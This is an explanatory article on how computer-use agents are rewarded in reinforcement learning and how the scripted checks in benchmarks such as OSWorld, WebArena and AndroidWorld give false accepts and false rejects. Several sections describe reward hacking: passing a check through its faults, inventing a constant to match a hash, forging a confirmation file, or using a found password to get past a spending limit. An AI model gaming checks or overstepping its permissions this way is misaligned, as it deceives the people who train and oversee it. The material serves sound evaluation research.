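# Reward design for computer-use agents without a reliable checker

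## How computer-use agents are rewarded, and why checking is hard

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and sometimes commands. Because it uses the same windows and menus as a person, it can operate software that has no programming interface, such as an old accounting system or some web portals. Commercial agents already browse the web, manage files and run desktop applications. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A wrong score therefore reinforces the wrong behaviour, and scoring attempts correctly in everyday software is harder than it looks.

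A modest office request is enough to show most of the difficulty:

> "Submit an expense claim for the 12 March taxi ride, 48.50 euros, and save the confirmation as taxi.pdf in Receipts."

A person with the receipt at hand needs a few minutes for this, but real claims can be more complicated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 108 long computer workflows, includes a reimbursement claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, fill in a legacy portal, match receipts against email and bank records, and respond to a message that changes the task halfway through. The taxi claim is hard to check even without these complications.

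### The loop of screenshot and action

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set out the loop that later benchmarks have built on. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the desktop, sometimes with the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on screen. It responds with an action, such as a click at given pixel coordinates, a key combination or a line of text. It then receives a new screenshot showing the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it concludes that the task is impossible, or runs out of steps. The original experiments allowed 15 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* allows 500, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on it.

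One pass through this loop, from instruction to stop, is a run. Its record, which papers call a trajectory or a rollout, contains the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the agent wrote down. For the taxi claim, the agent might open the portal, start a new claim, type the date and amount, attach the receipt, press Submit, print the confirmation page to a PDF in the right folder and output DONE.

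However, DONE is only the agent's own statement. An agent can output it while the portal shows an error about a missing cost centre, so something outside the agent has to establish whether the task was done.

### A task in three parts

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a training task as a triple (t, s, r). Here t is an instruction in plain language, s is a reproducible starting state of the machine, and r is a reward function that maps the machine's state to a number between 0 and 1. For the taxi claim, t is the sentence quoted above. The starting state s could be a desktop with a browser logged in to the expense portal, no claim yet for 12 March, a taxi receipt in the mailbox and an empty folder named Receipts. The function r returns 1 if the claim and the file are both in order afterwards. Otherwise it returns 0, or a number in between if half the job is done.

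Training needs many runs from the same starting state, so that state has to be resettable. Xie and colleagues use virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose complete state can be saved as a snapshot and restored. The machine is also disposable, so an agent that deletes the wrong directory does no lasting harm.

All three parts must fit together. If someone leaves an old taxi.pdf in Receipts when preparing the starting state, a reward function that looks for the file gives partial credit to an agent that did nothing. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing one triple by hand takes hours of expert effort, and each new application needs its own set-up procedure and has different places to look for evidence. They blame this effort, more than any shortcoming of the algorithms, for why training sets for computer use are small compared with those for mathematics or programming.

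The word "checker" covers whatever assigns the reward to a run, whether a script, a model or a person.

### From a verdict to an update

In the standard setting, the agent receives its only reward at the end of a run, 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces, gives 50 to 200 steps as the usual length of a run. The agent therefore has to learn about all of those steps from a single number.

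Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is one of the common ways to do this. It judges a run by comparison with other runs of the same task. The agent attempts the task G times from the same starting state, the checker gives each run a reward r₁ to r_G, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every run:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The update makes a run's actions more probable if its reward is above the mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it is below (a negative advantage). A clipping term limits how far one update can move the model.

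Suppose the agent tries the taxi claim eight times and two runs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing run about −0.58. If only one run in eight passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a passing run more strongly when passes are rarer in its group, whether or not the verdict was correct.

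If all eight runs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, gives the usual remedy of adding a small constant to the denominator. This prevents the division by zero, but the agent still learns nothing from the group. For this reason, *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), which trains a model to locate elements on a screen, had the model attempt each task eight times before training and kept only tasks with a pass rate between 0 and 75%.

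Wang and colleagues trained an agent with a close relative of GRPO that uses the same advantage, and observed that such a comparison can favour unintended habits. Each run had a fixed budget of steps. During training, the agent began to pack several actions into one turn, such as the three clicks of a File, Export, PDF menu, and its runs became 33 to 45% shorter with the same performance. The researchers attribute this to the budget, since runs that finished in time outscored runs that timed out. This habit was useful, but the same pressure would favour a harmful habit just as readily if it raised the score.

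An *outcome reward* scores the result of the whole run. GRPO in its basic form spreads the resulting advantage over everything the agent did, so if the agent opens the wrong menu twice but still completes the taxi claim, training also reinforces opening the wrong menu. A *process reward* scores the quality of the steps or sub-goals, whatever the final result. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, divides a run into groups of actions that serve one sub-goal, estimates a reward for each action and each group, and uses these estimates to adjust GRPO's advantage step by step.

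Partial credit differs from a process reward, although the two are easy to confuse. *OSWorld 2.0* scores each task on about 27 checkpoints, but it applies all of them to the final state of the machine and ignores the order of the agent's steps, so the score is still an outcome reward, only a more detailed one. Partial and pass/fail scores can differ widely on long tasks. In the benchmark's 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. A pass/fail reward would score most of that partial progress the same as no progress.

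### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

A *false accept* is a failed run that the checker passes. For example, the agent saved taxi.pdf but left the claim as a draft, and the checker looked only for the file. A *false reject* is a successful run that the checker fails, as when the agent properly filed the claim under "Local transport" but the script accepted only "Taxi". Papers usually call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives".

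In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 10.7% were false rejects and another 4.7% were due to broken tasks. Their sample contained no recorded successes, so they could not estimate the rate of false accepts.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns reward through a fault in the checker rather than by doing the task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses nearly the same definition and cites observations of it in frontier models on coding and optimisation tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of such a fault in computer use. A task asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker tests only the waypoints, so a driving route through the same points earns the credit.

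It is less clear whether an agent that submits the driving route has hacked anything, because it may simply have picked the wrong travel mode. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classifies a pass as hacking only if the record of the run shows a concrete illegitimate mechanism that produced it. In one such case, an agent had seen the first characters of the expected hash (a code computed from data) and made up a constant that produced a hash starting with the same characters. If an agent only submitted inadequate work that the check was too weak to catch, the paper records an unearned pass but not hacking. The distinction is useful for understanding an agent's behaviour, but the training update rewards both runs equally, so a shortcut that one run hit by accident can become more frequent in later ones.

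### Why an answer key does not carry over

Reinforcement learning of this kind had its early successes in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the checker as a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer.

Even checking an answer against a known one can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers in a set of 500 and wrongly accepted none. It rejected 0.028672, for example, because the key gave the same number as the fraction 448/15625. A language model used as the checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Comparing numerical values fixes the fraction problem but can introduce another error. *Where the Verifier Fails*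 found a checker whose tolerance grew with the size of the number, so it accepted answers that were off by one once they reached 10,000. Still, the rule-based errors here concern the form of an answer whose correct value is known.

The taxi claim has no such value on file. Two employees could both do it properly and leave their machines in different states. If one downloads the confirmation with the portal's own button and the other prints the page from the browser, the two PDF files will have almost no bytes in common. One employee might write "Taxi to airport" in the description field while the other leaves it blank. Xie and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks for assuming a single solution per task and so penalising correct alternatives. Dong and colleagues point out that a hard-coded check of a text string, a web address or a machine state can also penalise them. A looser check accepts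 more of the correct alternatives, but also more failures. For some requests, nobody can specify in advance which results should pass. *OSWorld 2.0* uses tolerant checks where the range of valid results can be bounded, and otherwise tightens the instruction or drops the task. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes some of the loosely worded requests that people make.

Much of what matters also never appears on screen. Hu and colleagues model the setting as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot, rather than the true state of the environment (files, databases, application memory, network state). The portal may show a green "Submitted" banner even though the server has stored the claim as 4,850 euros because it reads the decimal point differently. The file manager may show taxi.pdf in Receipts even though the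 file contains the login page. A checker that has only the screenshots cannot detect these errors either. A checker with access to the machine can inspect more than the screen, but its author must first work out where the application keeps the evidence. For the mail program Thunderbird, this led Xie and colleagues to reverse-engineering tools for decrypting account information. Checking the final state also reveals little about how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues concede that their own rewards cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that happens to recreate the same result.

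Eight training runs on a company's real expense portal would file eight claims for one taxi ride. From the second run onward, the starting state would already contain a claim for 12 March, which spoils the comparison GRPO depends on. Wang and colleagues rule out real websites for training because logins, rate limits and unrepeatable state prevent a program from setting up, inspecting or resetting them. The original *OSWorld* had this problem on a small scale. Its maintainers warn on the project page that eight tasks involving Google Drive may fail to initialise, because of changed network addresses among other causes, and they allow people to leave those tasks out.

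The usual solution is to build a replica of the website or service. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Wang and colleagues had coding models build 94 imitation web applications whose state a program can set, read and reset. On a replica of the expense portal, a checker can query the stored claim. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their replicas leave out login procedures, connections to other companies' services, network delays and rare server failures. An agent trained on these replicas first encounters such conditions on the real site, where the checker can no longer query the database.

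Despite these problems, Hu and colleagues count graphical software among the more checkable settings for training, since a run leaves traces such as a changed web address, a filled form or a confirmed transaction. Their view seems fair when the comparison is with grading free text. They also caution that these traces are incomplete when goals are ambiguous or depend on a user's preferences, and that agents can game them.

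### Four possible checkers

Four kinds of checker could supply the reward for the taxi claim. A *scripted end-state check* is a program that runs after the agent stops, looks up the claim in the portal's database and the file in the folder, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. A person can replay the screenshots and say whether the work is acceptable, as human reviewers did for 104 of the runs that Dong and colleagues audited. A *judge* is a model that reads the record of the run and gives a verdict without touching the machine. An *interactive verifier* is a model that operates the machine after the run, opening the claim and the PDF to gather evidence before giving a verdict.

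## What a scripted end-state check tests and what it leaves out

Every scripted check reads evidence from the machine and compares it with what the task's author expected. The most influential benchmarks differ mainly in where they get that evidence. *OSWorld* reads files and application settings on a desktop, *WebArena* reads the agent's answers and web pages, and *AndroidWorld* reads a phone's storage.

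### Fetching the state and comparing it

In *OSWorld*, Xie and colleagues give each task a configuration file that covers set-up, post-processing and scoring. Its set-up entries name the snapshot to restore, the files to download and the windows to open. After the agent stops, post-processing steps may save an open document or bring a window to the front to make the evidence easy to retrieve. A *getter* function then fetches the evidence, and an *evaluator* function compares it with the values the task's author specified and returns the score.

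One task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the small records a website uses to recognise a returning browser. The getter copies the browser's cookie data out of the virtual machine, and the evaluator checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. An agent passes if it deletes only those cookies, but it also passes if it deletes every cookie in the browser and logs the user out of every other site, because the evaluator checks only for Amazon's cookies.

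Getters vary widely between applications. For office documents, the script usually opens the finished file and either compares it with a reference file or reads a single property, such as the page style. To read the internal settings of the code editor VS Code, the researchers wrote an extension and installed it in the virtual machine. Some tasks depend on live facts, such as a researcher's citation count, so the getter looks up the figure on the web when the check runs.

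The 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions. Writing and examining the check for one task took about two hours on average. Two authors who had not written the task then attempted it, partly to find cases where the check gave the wrong result. Xie and colleagues still expected some false accepts and false rejects, and left further testing to future work.

When post-processing saves the document, a pass doesn't show whether the agent saved its work. For the 30 tasks judged impossible, the agent earns the reward by outputting FAIL, so the evidence is the agent's own statement.

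### Matching answers, addresses and page text

In many web tasks the agent has to find information, so the script checks a written answer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and defines three ways to compare an answer with a reference. *Exact match* requires identical text. *Must include* requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer. *Fuzzy match* uses a language model to decide whether the two mean the same thing, so "2h58min" and "2:58" both count. This makes the script partly dependent on a model's judgment. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, with audited reference answers and deterministic evaluators.

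Each rule has its own weakness. For a task to find the customer with a given phone number, the check requires the name Sean Miller and his email address to appear in the answer. An agent that pasted in the whole customer list would pass. For a task to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the check requires the browser's address to exactly match one expected address. An agent that reached the same list with a harmless sorting option in the address would fail.

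Tasks that change a website need a *locator*, which is a database query, a call to the site's own programming interface or a snippet of JavaScript that picks out part of a page. One such task is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC" on the forum. The check goes through these steps:

1. It takes the address of the newest post from the last state of the run.
2. It opens that post and extracts its text with a line of JavaScript.
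3. It tests whether the address belongs to the forum named "nyc".
4. It tests whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

The post "Nobody should own a car in NYC" passes every step, although it isn't a question, while "Do I need a car in New York City?" fails at the last step. The string comparison wrongly accepts the first post and wrongly rejects the second, and no choice of key phrase prevents both errors for every wording. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of tedious web tasks, still uses the same protocol of matching text, addresses and page content.

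### Reading a phone's storage

Text on a page can change with every redesign, so *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) checks the phone's stored data instead wherever it can. Its 116 tasks run in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone, and the checks use a developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge to read files, app databases and system settings. The paper argues that this evidence is more durable than what appears on screen, and that one function can serve many apps because apps tend to store data in the same few ways. Where reading the stored data is impractical, the check uses screen elements, as in a task to set a timer without starting it.

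The tasks are templates filled with random values, so the check has to work for any values. One template asks the agent to create a note with a given name and text in the app Markor, then send the whole note to a given phone number by text message. Before the run, the benchmark resets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 and fills in the name, text and number. After the run, one function tests whether the file exists with exactly that text, and another tests whether a message with that text to that number exists. The reward is the average of the two results, so an agent that writes the note but never sends it earns 0.5.

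Rawles and colleagues value such partial rewards because they give a learning agent credit for progress towards the full task. But half credit can count for as much as full credit under GRPO, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If one run in a group of eight earns 0.5 and the others earn nothing, that run's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.

Another template asks for a new drawing with a given name in the Pictures folder. Its check tests only whether a file exists at that path. A blank canvas passes, as would any other file saved there.

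For apps that keep their data in a database, Rawles and colleagues test for new and deleted rows. This checks more than whether a matching record exists, because identifying a new row requires comparing the table with its earlier contents. Still, *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, lists 13 *AndroidWorld* tasks as having a design or metric that is problematic for evaluation.

### A first check for the taxi claim

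The taxi claim can borrow from all of these designs. Suppose the portal is a replica with a database that a script can query, and the ride took place in 2026. A hurried author might write this:

```
row  = find_in("claims", date = "2026-03-12",
               amount = 48.50, status = "submitted")
file = exists("Receipts/taxi.pdf")

return 1 if row and file else 0
```

The script correctly fails an agent that leaves the claim as a draft, but it also passes some runs that went wrong. If the print dialogue produces a blank page and the agent saves it as taxi.pdf, the run passes because the file exists. If the portal is slow and the agent presses Submit twice, the database holds two claims for one ride, and the run passes because the script only checks that there is at least one. An agent might also open an old hotel claim to see how the form works and accidentally save it with a different amount.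 That run passes too, because the script never reads the hotel claim.

The same script also fails some runs that an accountant would accept. If the portal stores dates as typed, a claim dated "12/03/2026" fails because the script expects "2026-03-12". The portal may also let employees add a ride to their monthly expense report, with those entries stored in a table called "report_lines". A claim filed that way is valid, but it fails because the script checks only the "claims" table.

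### A stricter check and its costs

A more careful author records the database before the run, compares it with the database afterwards, and looks inside the PDF:

```
before = copy_of(database)        # just before the agent starts
# ... the agent works and stops ...
after  = copy_of(database)

added, changed, removed = compare(before, after, ignore = ROUTINE)

if count(added) != 1 or changed or removed:   return 0
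claim = added[0]
if claim.table != "claims":                   return 0
if parse_date(claim.date) != 12 March 2026:   return 0
if claim.amount != 48.50:                     return 0
if claim.status != "submitted":               return 0

text = text_of("Receipts/taxi.pdf")           # empty if no file
if claim.confirmation_number not in text:     return 0
return 1
```

The double submission now fails because it adds two rows, and the altered hotel claim fails because a row has changed. The blank PDF fails because it lacks the confirmation number. Checking for that number also catches a PDF left over from an earlier claim, which would carry a different number because the portal generates one at each submission.

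Without the ROUTINE list, the check would fail every run. Logging in updates the time of the user's last visit, and a single submission may write a log entry, a record of the attachment and an item in the approver's queue. Whoever writes the check has to file a claim by hand, see what changes, and exempt whatever belongs to normal operation. Each exemption can also hide an error. If the check ignores the attachments table, it cannot detect that the agent attached last week's restaurant bill. The list also depends on the route its writer happened to take, and going through the monthly report would leave a different set of changes.

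Parsing the date more leniently is also risky, because "03/12/2026" means 12 March to an American and 3 December to most Europeans. A parser that accepts both readings also accepts a claim for the wrong day, but allowing only one may reject an agent that followed the portal's own regional setting.

The table compares the verdicts of the two scripts with the right ones.

| What the agent did | Right verdict | First check | Stricter check |
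|---|---|---|---|
| Filed one claim and saved the confirmation | pass | pass | pass |
| Saved a blank taxi.pdf | fail | pass | fail |
| Submitted the claim twice | fail | pass | fail |
| Altered a hotel claim along the way | fail | pass | fail |
| Typed the date as 12/03/2026 | pass | fail | pass |
| Added the ride to the monthly report | pass | fail | fail |
| Saved the confirmation as an image inside a PDF | pass | pass | fail |
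| Attached the wrong receipt | fail | pass | pass |
| Typed the confirmation number into an empty document and saved it as taxi.pdf | fail | pass | pass |

The stricter script is clearly better, but it gets one run wrong that the first script got right. In that run, the confirmation page was saved as an image, so ordinary text extraction returns nothing even though a person can read the page. Adding text recognition would fix that case but would cause new errors whenever it misread a digit.

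The last row of the table matters more for training. An agent is unlikely to make up a confirmation document on its first attempt. But if printing often fails and a document with just the number earns the full reward, training reinforces the substitute whenever it occurs. The check's author could also require the PDF to include the amount, the date and the portal's letterhead. Each added requirement makes forgery more work but also rejects some legitimate confirmations, such as the short version that the portal shows on a narrow screen.

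### Where the gaps come from

A scripted end-state check tests a condition on the machine's final state. The user's request also covers the content of the result, how the agent produced it and everything that should stay unchanged. A simple script uses only the final state, while a stricter one also uses the starting state. With either script, two runs that start and end in the same states get the same reward, whatever happened in between. Adding more conditions on those two states cannot change this.

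Zhou and colleagues define their reward more broadly, as a function of all the actions and states in a run, so a script could in principle check intermediate steps too. In their paper's worked examples, though, the script checks the agent's answer, the current URL or the newest post.

The errors in the examples so far fall into six classes, and they call for different remedies.

A request usually implies more conditions than its author writes down, and the script tests even fewer than the written ones. It misses the wrong receipt in the taxi claim, for example, and *OSWorld 2.0* credits a driving route as a walking route. Adding a missing check takes one more line of code, but noticing that it's missing is harder. An agent that doesn't know the cost centre may invent one, and the script won't detect this if its author never thought of the cost centre.

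**Some checks test that a file exists but not what it contains.** The blank drawing and the blank PDF both pass because a file with the right name is in the right place. *AndroidWorld*'s note task avoids this problem by comparing the file with the text in the instruction, which works because the instruction gives the exact wording. "Write a polite reply to the landlord" provides no reference text. A script can test that the reply exists, has some length and mentions the rent, but a reader has to judge whether it is polite.

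A scripted check can reject valid results. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a report on repairs to *OSWorld* by the group behind it, describes several cases. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while an agent that selects them one by one does not. Both results are fine, but the original check accepted only one. Another task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't specify what to do with their header rows. A third asks for a change to VS Code's background, which *OSWorld* had labeled impossible because the program has no suitable built-in option, although an extension can do it. Under the rule for impossible tasks, an agent would earn the reward for giving up but not for finding the extension.

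XLANG Lab's repairs add accepted solutions or loosen the comparison. Some spreadsheet checks now ignore dollar signs in currency fields. Some PDF checks compare pages by perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image's rough appearance, so small visual differences no longer matter. These repairs are sensible for their tasks but not safe to reuse on others. In a claim for 48.50 euros, the currency sign is part of the content, and a page that shows 43.50 instead of 48.50 looks nearly the same.

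**Side effects** are changes the agent made that the user did not ask for, such as the altered hotel claim or the loss of every other site's cookies. Xie and colleagues write that their evaluation functions do little to check for unnecessary damaging actions, and that they found no efficient way to detect hidden side effects on a complete computer. The evidence is often still on the machine when the script runs, but the script has to separate it from harmless changes. Even in a perfect run, browsers write caches and applications update their lists of recent files, so a comparison of the whole disk would list a deleted folder among thousands of harmless changes. A comparison of a few chosen places, like the stricter check's comparison of the portal database, finds damage only in those places. If the agent deleted the taxi company's email after copying the amount from it, the stricter check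 would still return 1.

An agent can reach the correct end state by a method its instructions forbid. When XLANG Lab clarified ambiguous tasks, it added restrictions such as using only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP, or not launching a separate web browser. A check that opens the finished image can confirm its format and pixels, but an agent could have made the same image with a script outside GIMP. In the taxi claim, an agent might find the manager's password in a saved note and use it to get past a spending limit, or tick a box to declare that the paper receipt is in the post. The new row could be the same as after an honest submission.

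A log sometimes shows how the agent reached the final state, if the application keeps one and the check's author thought to read it. Otherwise the evidence is in the record of the run, which an end-state check does not use. Some harm also leaves no trace in the final state because the agent undid the action that caused it. If an agent submits a claim twice and then deletes the duplicate, only one new row remains, but the approver may already have received two notifications.

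A scripted check can read only the machines its author controls. For tasks about writing an email, Xie and colleagues use the accessibility tree to inspect the text in the composing window before the agent sends it. This confirms what the draft contained, but not whether the message would have reached the right person. Rawles and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. That makes the checks reproducible but excludes banking, most messaging services and anything else that keeps its records on a company's server.

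A replica of the expense portal lets the script check some of this evidence, but a claim also has effects beyond the portal. If the real portal passes approved claims to an outside payroll provider, the script can confirm that the portal marked the claim as sent, but not that the provider received 48.50 euros for the right employee, because that record is on a server the script cannot query.

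## Audits of hand-written checks

Before the first release of *OSWorld* in April 2024, its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checking. Over the next 15 months, outside users including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance reported about 300 further problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months confirming and fixing them, and released the result in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

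### Repairing OSWorld

Many of the problems arose because live websites had changed since the developers wrote the tasks. The network-testing site speedtest.net removed the export function that one task depended on, and the car rental site Budget.com added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Other sites changed their page structure, so checks that looked for a particular element no longer found it. XLANG Lab rewrote some of these checks to read the web address instead, replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with the similar Ticketek, and marked tasks that were likely to break again. A web address changes less often than a page's layout, but it is weaker evidence of success, because a page with the right address can still display an error.

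When an instruction allowed several results, as in the double-spacing and file-joining tasks, the team mostly extended the list of accepted answers. It kept the instruction's wording where it could, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones.

Some faults were ordinary programming errors. A check for e-books multiplied its component scores, so a single zero made the whole score zero. The repaired version averages them. Another task asked the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. The set-up script moved the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. If it hadn't, the agent started from the wrong state and could fail the check even if it followed the instruction correctly.

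The 300 reports are not a random sample of the errors. XLANG Lab observes that most people who find a problem have no reason to report it, and that some change the tasks in their own copy to get higher scores. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, at least lists the corrections its developers made to *WebArena*, which range from spelling and date formats to wrong reference answers. Even if all such corrections are justified, they make the scores hard to compare with anyone else's. The reports probably also over-represent false rejects, because developers have a reason to investigate when their agent completes a task and scores zero, but not when it passes undeservedly.

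### Reading every task

After these repairs, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed *OSWorld* without relying on complaints. One reviewer inspected all 361 tasks that don't use Google Drive, and a second independently reviewed a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks still had errors serious enough to make them invalid.

Their examples include checks that reject correct work and checks that accept bad work. In one task, the instruction is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires a pick-up and return time of 12 PM, which is not in the instruction. In another, the agent is told to "zoom out a little bit" in a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The check requires only a lower zoom level, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. In a third task, the reference answer for a median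 price is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27, so the check fails an agent that calculates correctly and passes one that makes the same mistake as the task's author.

The 10% figure depends on what counts as an error. For example, one task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes also form a group. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, and the other thought a sensible reader would guess the intended meaning. The reviewers also found that people more familiar with slides or code called instructions ambiguous less often.

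About 10% of the tasks still relied on live web data. The check for a TripAdvisor hotel search, for example, followed exact paths through the page's structure and would break with the next redesign. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such changes on the unrepaired benchmark in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken, and estimated that this lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS across the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent would have had to complete all 13 broken tasks to lose that much, so the figure is best read as the largest possible loss.

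Errors on this scale matter more as agents improve. By August 2026 the highest verified score had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. If one task in ten is invalid, faulty checks could account for many of the remaining failures. Scores above 90% are still possible, because an agent can pass an invalid task if its check is too lax. XLANG Lab has kept editing the tasks, so the current error rate may be lower than Epoch AI found.

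### WebArena from both sides

Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass a check without doing the task. They compiled a checklist of known weaknesses, applied it to ten agent benchmarks, and ran experiments to confirm each suspected fault. For checks that compare final states, the checklist requires the check to accept every state a successful agent could reach, to cover what should stay unchanged as well as what should change, and to use a target state too complex to reach by a trivial edit.

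Auditors of *WebArena* confirmed that an agent can pass some questions by listing many candidate answers. They also found that the language model that compares answers accepted an empty reply to questions that have no answer. Together these faults inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

The same audit found a more extreme case in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that work through software tools. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these requests the check passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. *OSWorld* has a milder version of this problem. About 8% of its tasks are impossible by design, so an agent that immediately outputs FAIL on every task would score about 8%.

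*WebChoreArena* reports a review of 229 *WebArena* tasks that three different agents had all failed, out of 684 tasks that didn't involve the map site. About 134 of the 229 had errors, 75 of them in the task's wording or reference answer and 59 in the evaluation. Agents are more likely to fail faulty tasks, so this share is a poor guide to the error rate among the other 455. Even if all 455 were sound, about a fifth of the 684 tasks would have an error.

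*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews every failed run by four configurations of a GPT-5.5 agent on a 165-task version of *WebArena*. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the record clearly showed that the agent had met the requirements. This turned 47 of the 468 recorded failures (10.0%) into successes. Dong and colleagues found a similar share, 10.7%, in their smaller sample from five benchmarks, but the share was higher in the *WebArena* part of that sample, where 5 of 23 failures were false rejects.

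The corrections also changed the apparent effect of giving the agent more steps. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 25 steps for one configuration, the automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43. After human review, the scores were 58 and 57. The agent completed almost the same number of tasks with the extra steps, but the check wrongly rejected more of them. The researchers mention that one common cause of false rejects is an incompatible final action after a valid result.

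*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks and repaired the benchmark. It replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for the answer's type, such as a date or a price. For tasks that change something on the site, it inspects the site's stored data. The new version reduced false rejects by about 11% for one baseline agent.

According to its documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* also requires agents to answer in a fixed format, with a field for the kind of operation performed, a field for the data found, and a status code that distinguishes, for example, a missing item from a lack of permission. An empty reply no longer passes as a correct "not available". An agent can now fail by filling in a field wrongly, but ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble producing the format.

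### Rules against expert labels

Measuring both kinds of error requires labels for the runs a check passed as well as those it failed. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models across five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers read each run's screenshots, actions and reasoning and labelled the run as successful or not. A second person also labelled one agent's *WebArena* runs and agreed with the first label on 89.3% of them, so the expert labels are somewhat uncertain.

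The benchmarks' own rules had a *precision* of 83.8% and a *recall* of 55.9%. Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that passed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP is the number of successful runs that pass, FP the number of failed runs that pass (false accepts), and FN the number of successful runs that are rejected (false rejects). For every 100 runs that the experts considered successful, the rules passed about 56 and rejected 44, and they also passed about 11 failed runs. False rejects therefore outnumbered false accepts by roughly four to one.

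In a typical false reject, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the name. Zhu and colleagues treat a wrong format as a real failure if the user specified the format, but this user had not, so the rejection was the checker's error.

The rules undercounted some agents' successes far more than others'. On *WebArena*, the experts judged that the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 55.1% of its runs, while the rules counted only 30.8% as successes. For the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, the two figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. As a result, the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on *WebArena*, although the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. Researchers cannot correct the scores by scaling them all up by the same factor, because that would leave the ranking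 unchanged.

Precision also varied with the kind of evidence. WorkArena's tasks take place in the business software ServiceNow, and its checks read specific fields in stored records, which leaves less room for differences in wording. Every WorkArena run that passed had succeeded, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 WorkArena failures they examined. These two results are not independent, because Dong and colleagues took their web runs from the *AgentRewardBench* collection. A sample of 24 without errors is also still compatible with an error rate of 10%. Precision was lowest on AssistantBench, which compares answers from the open web with a stored reference. Only 25% of the runs that passed had succeeded.

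### Settling disagreements by hand

Labelling more than a thousand runs takes a lot of work, so some researchers compare the script with a second checker and examine only the runs on which they disagree. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judge about 1,000 runs from the OmniGUIRewardBench collection. Codex disagreed with the script on 71 of them. A person reviewed those 71 runs without knowing which checker had given which verdict, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the script on 23.

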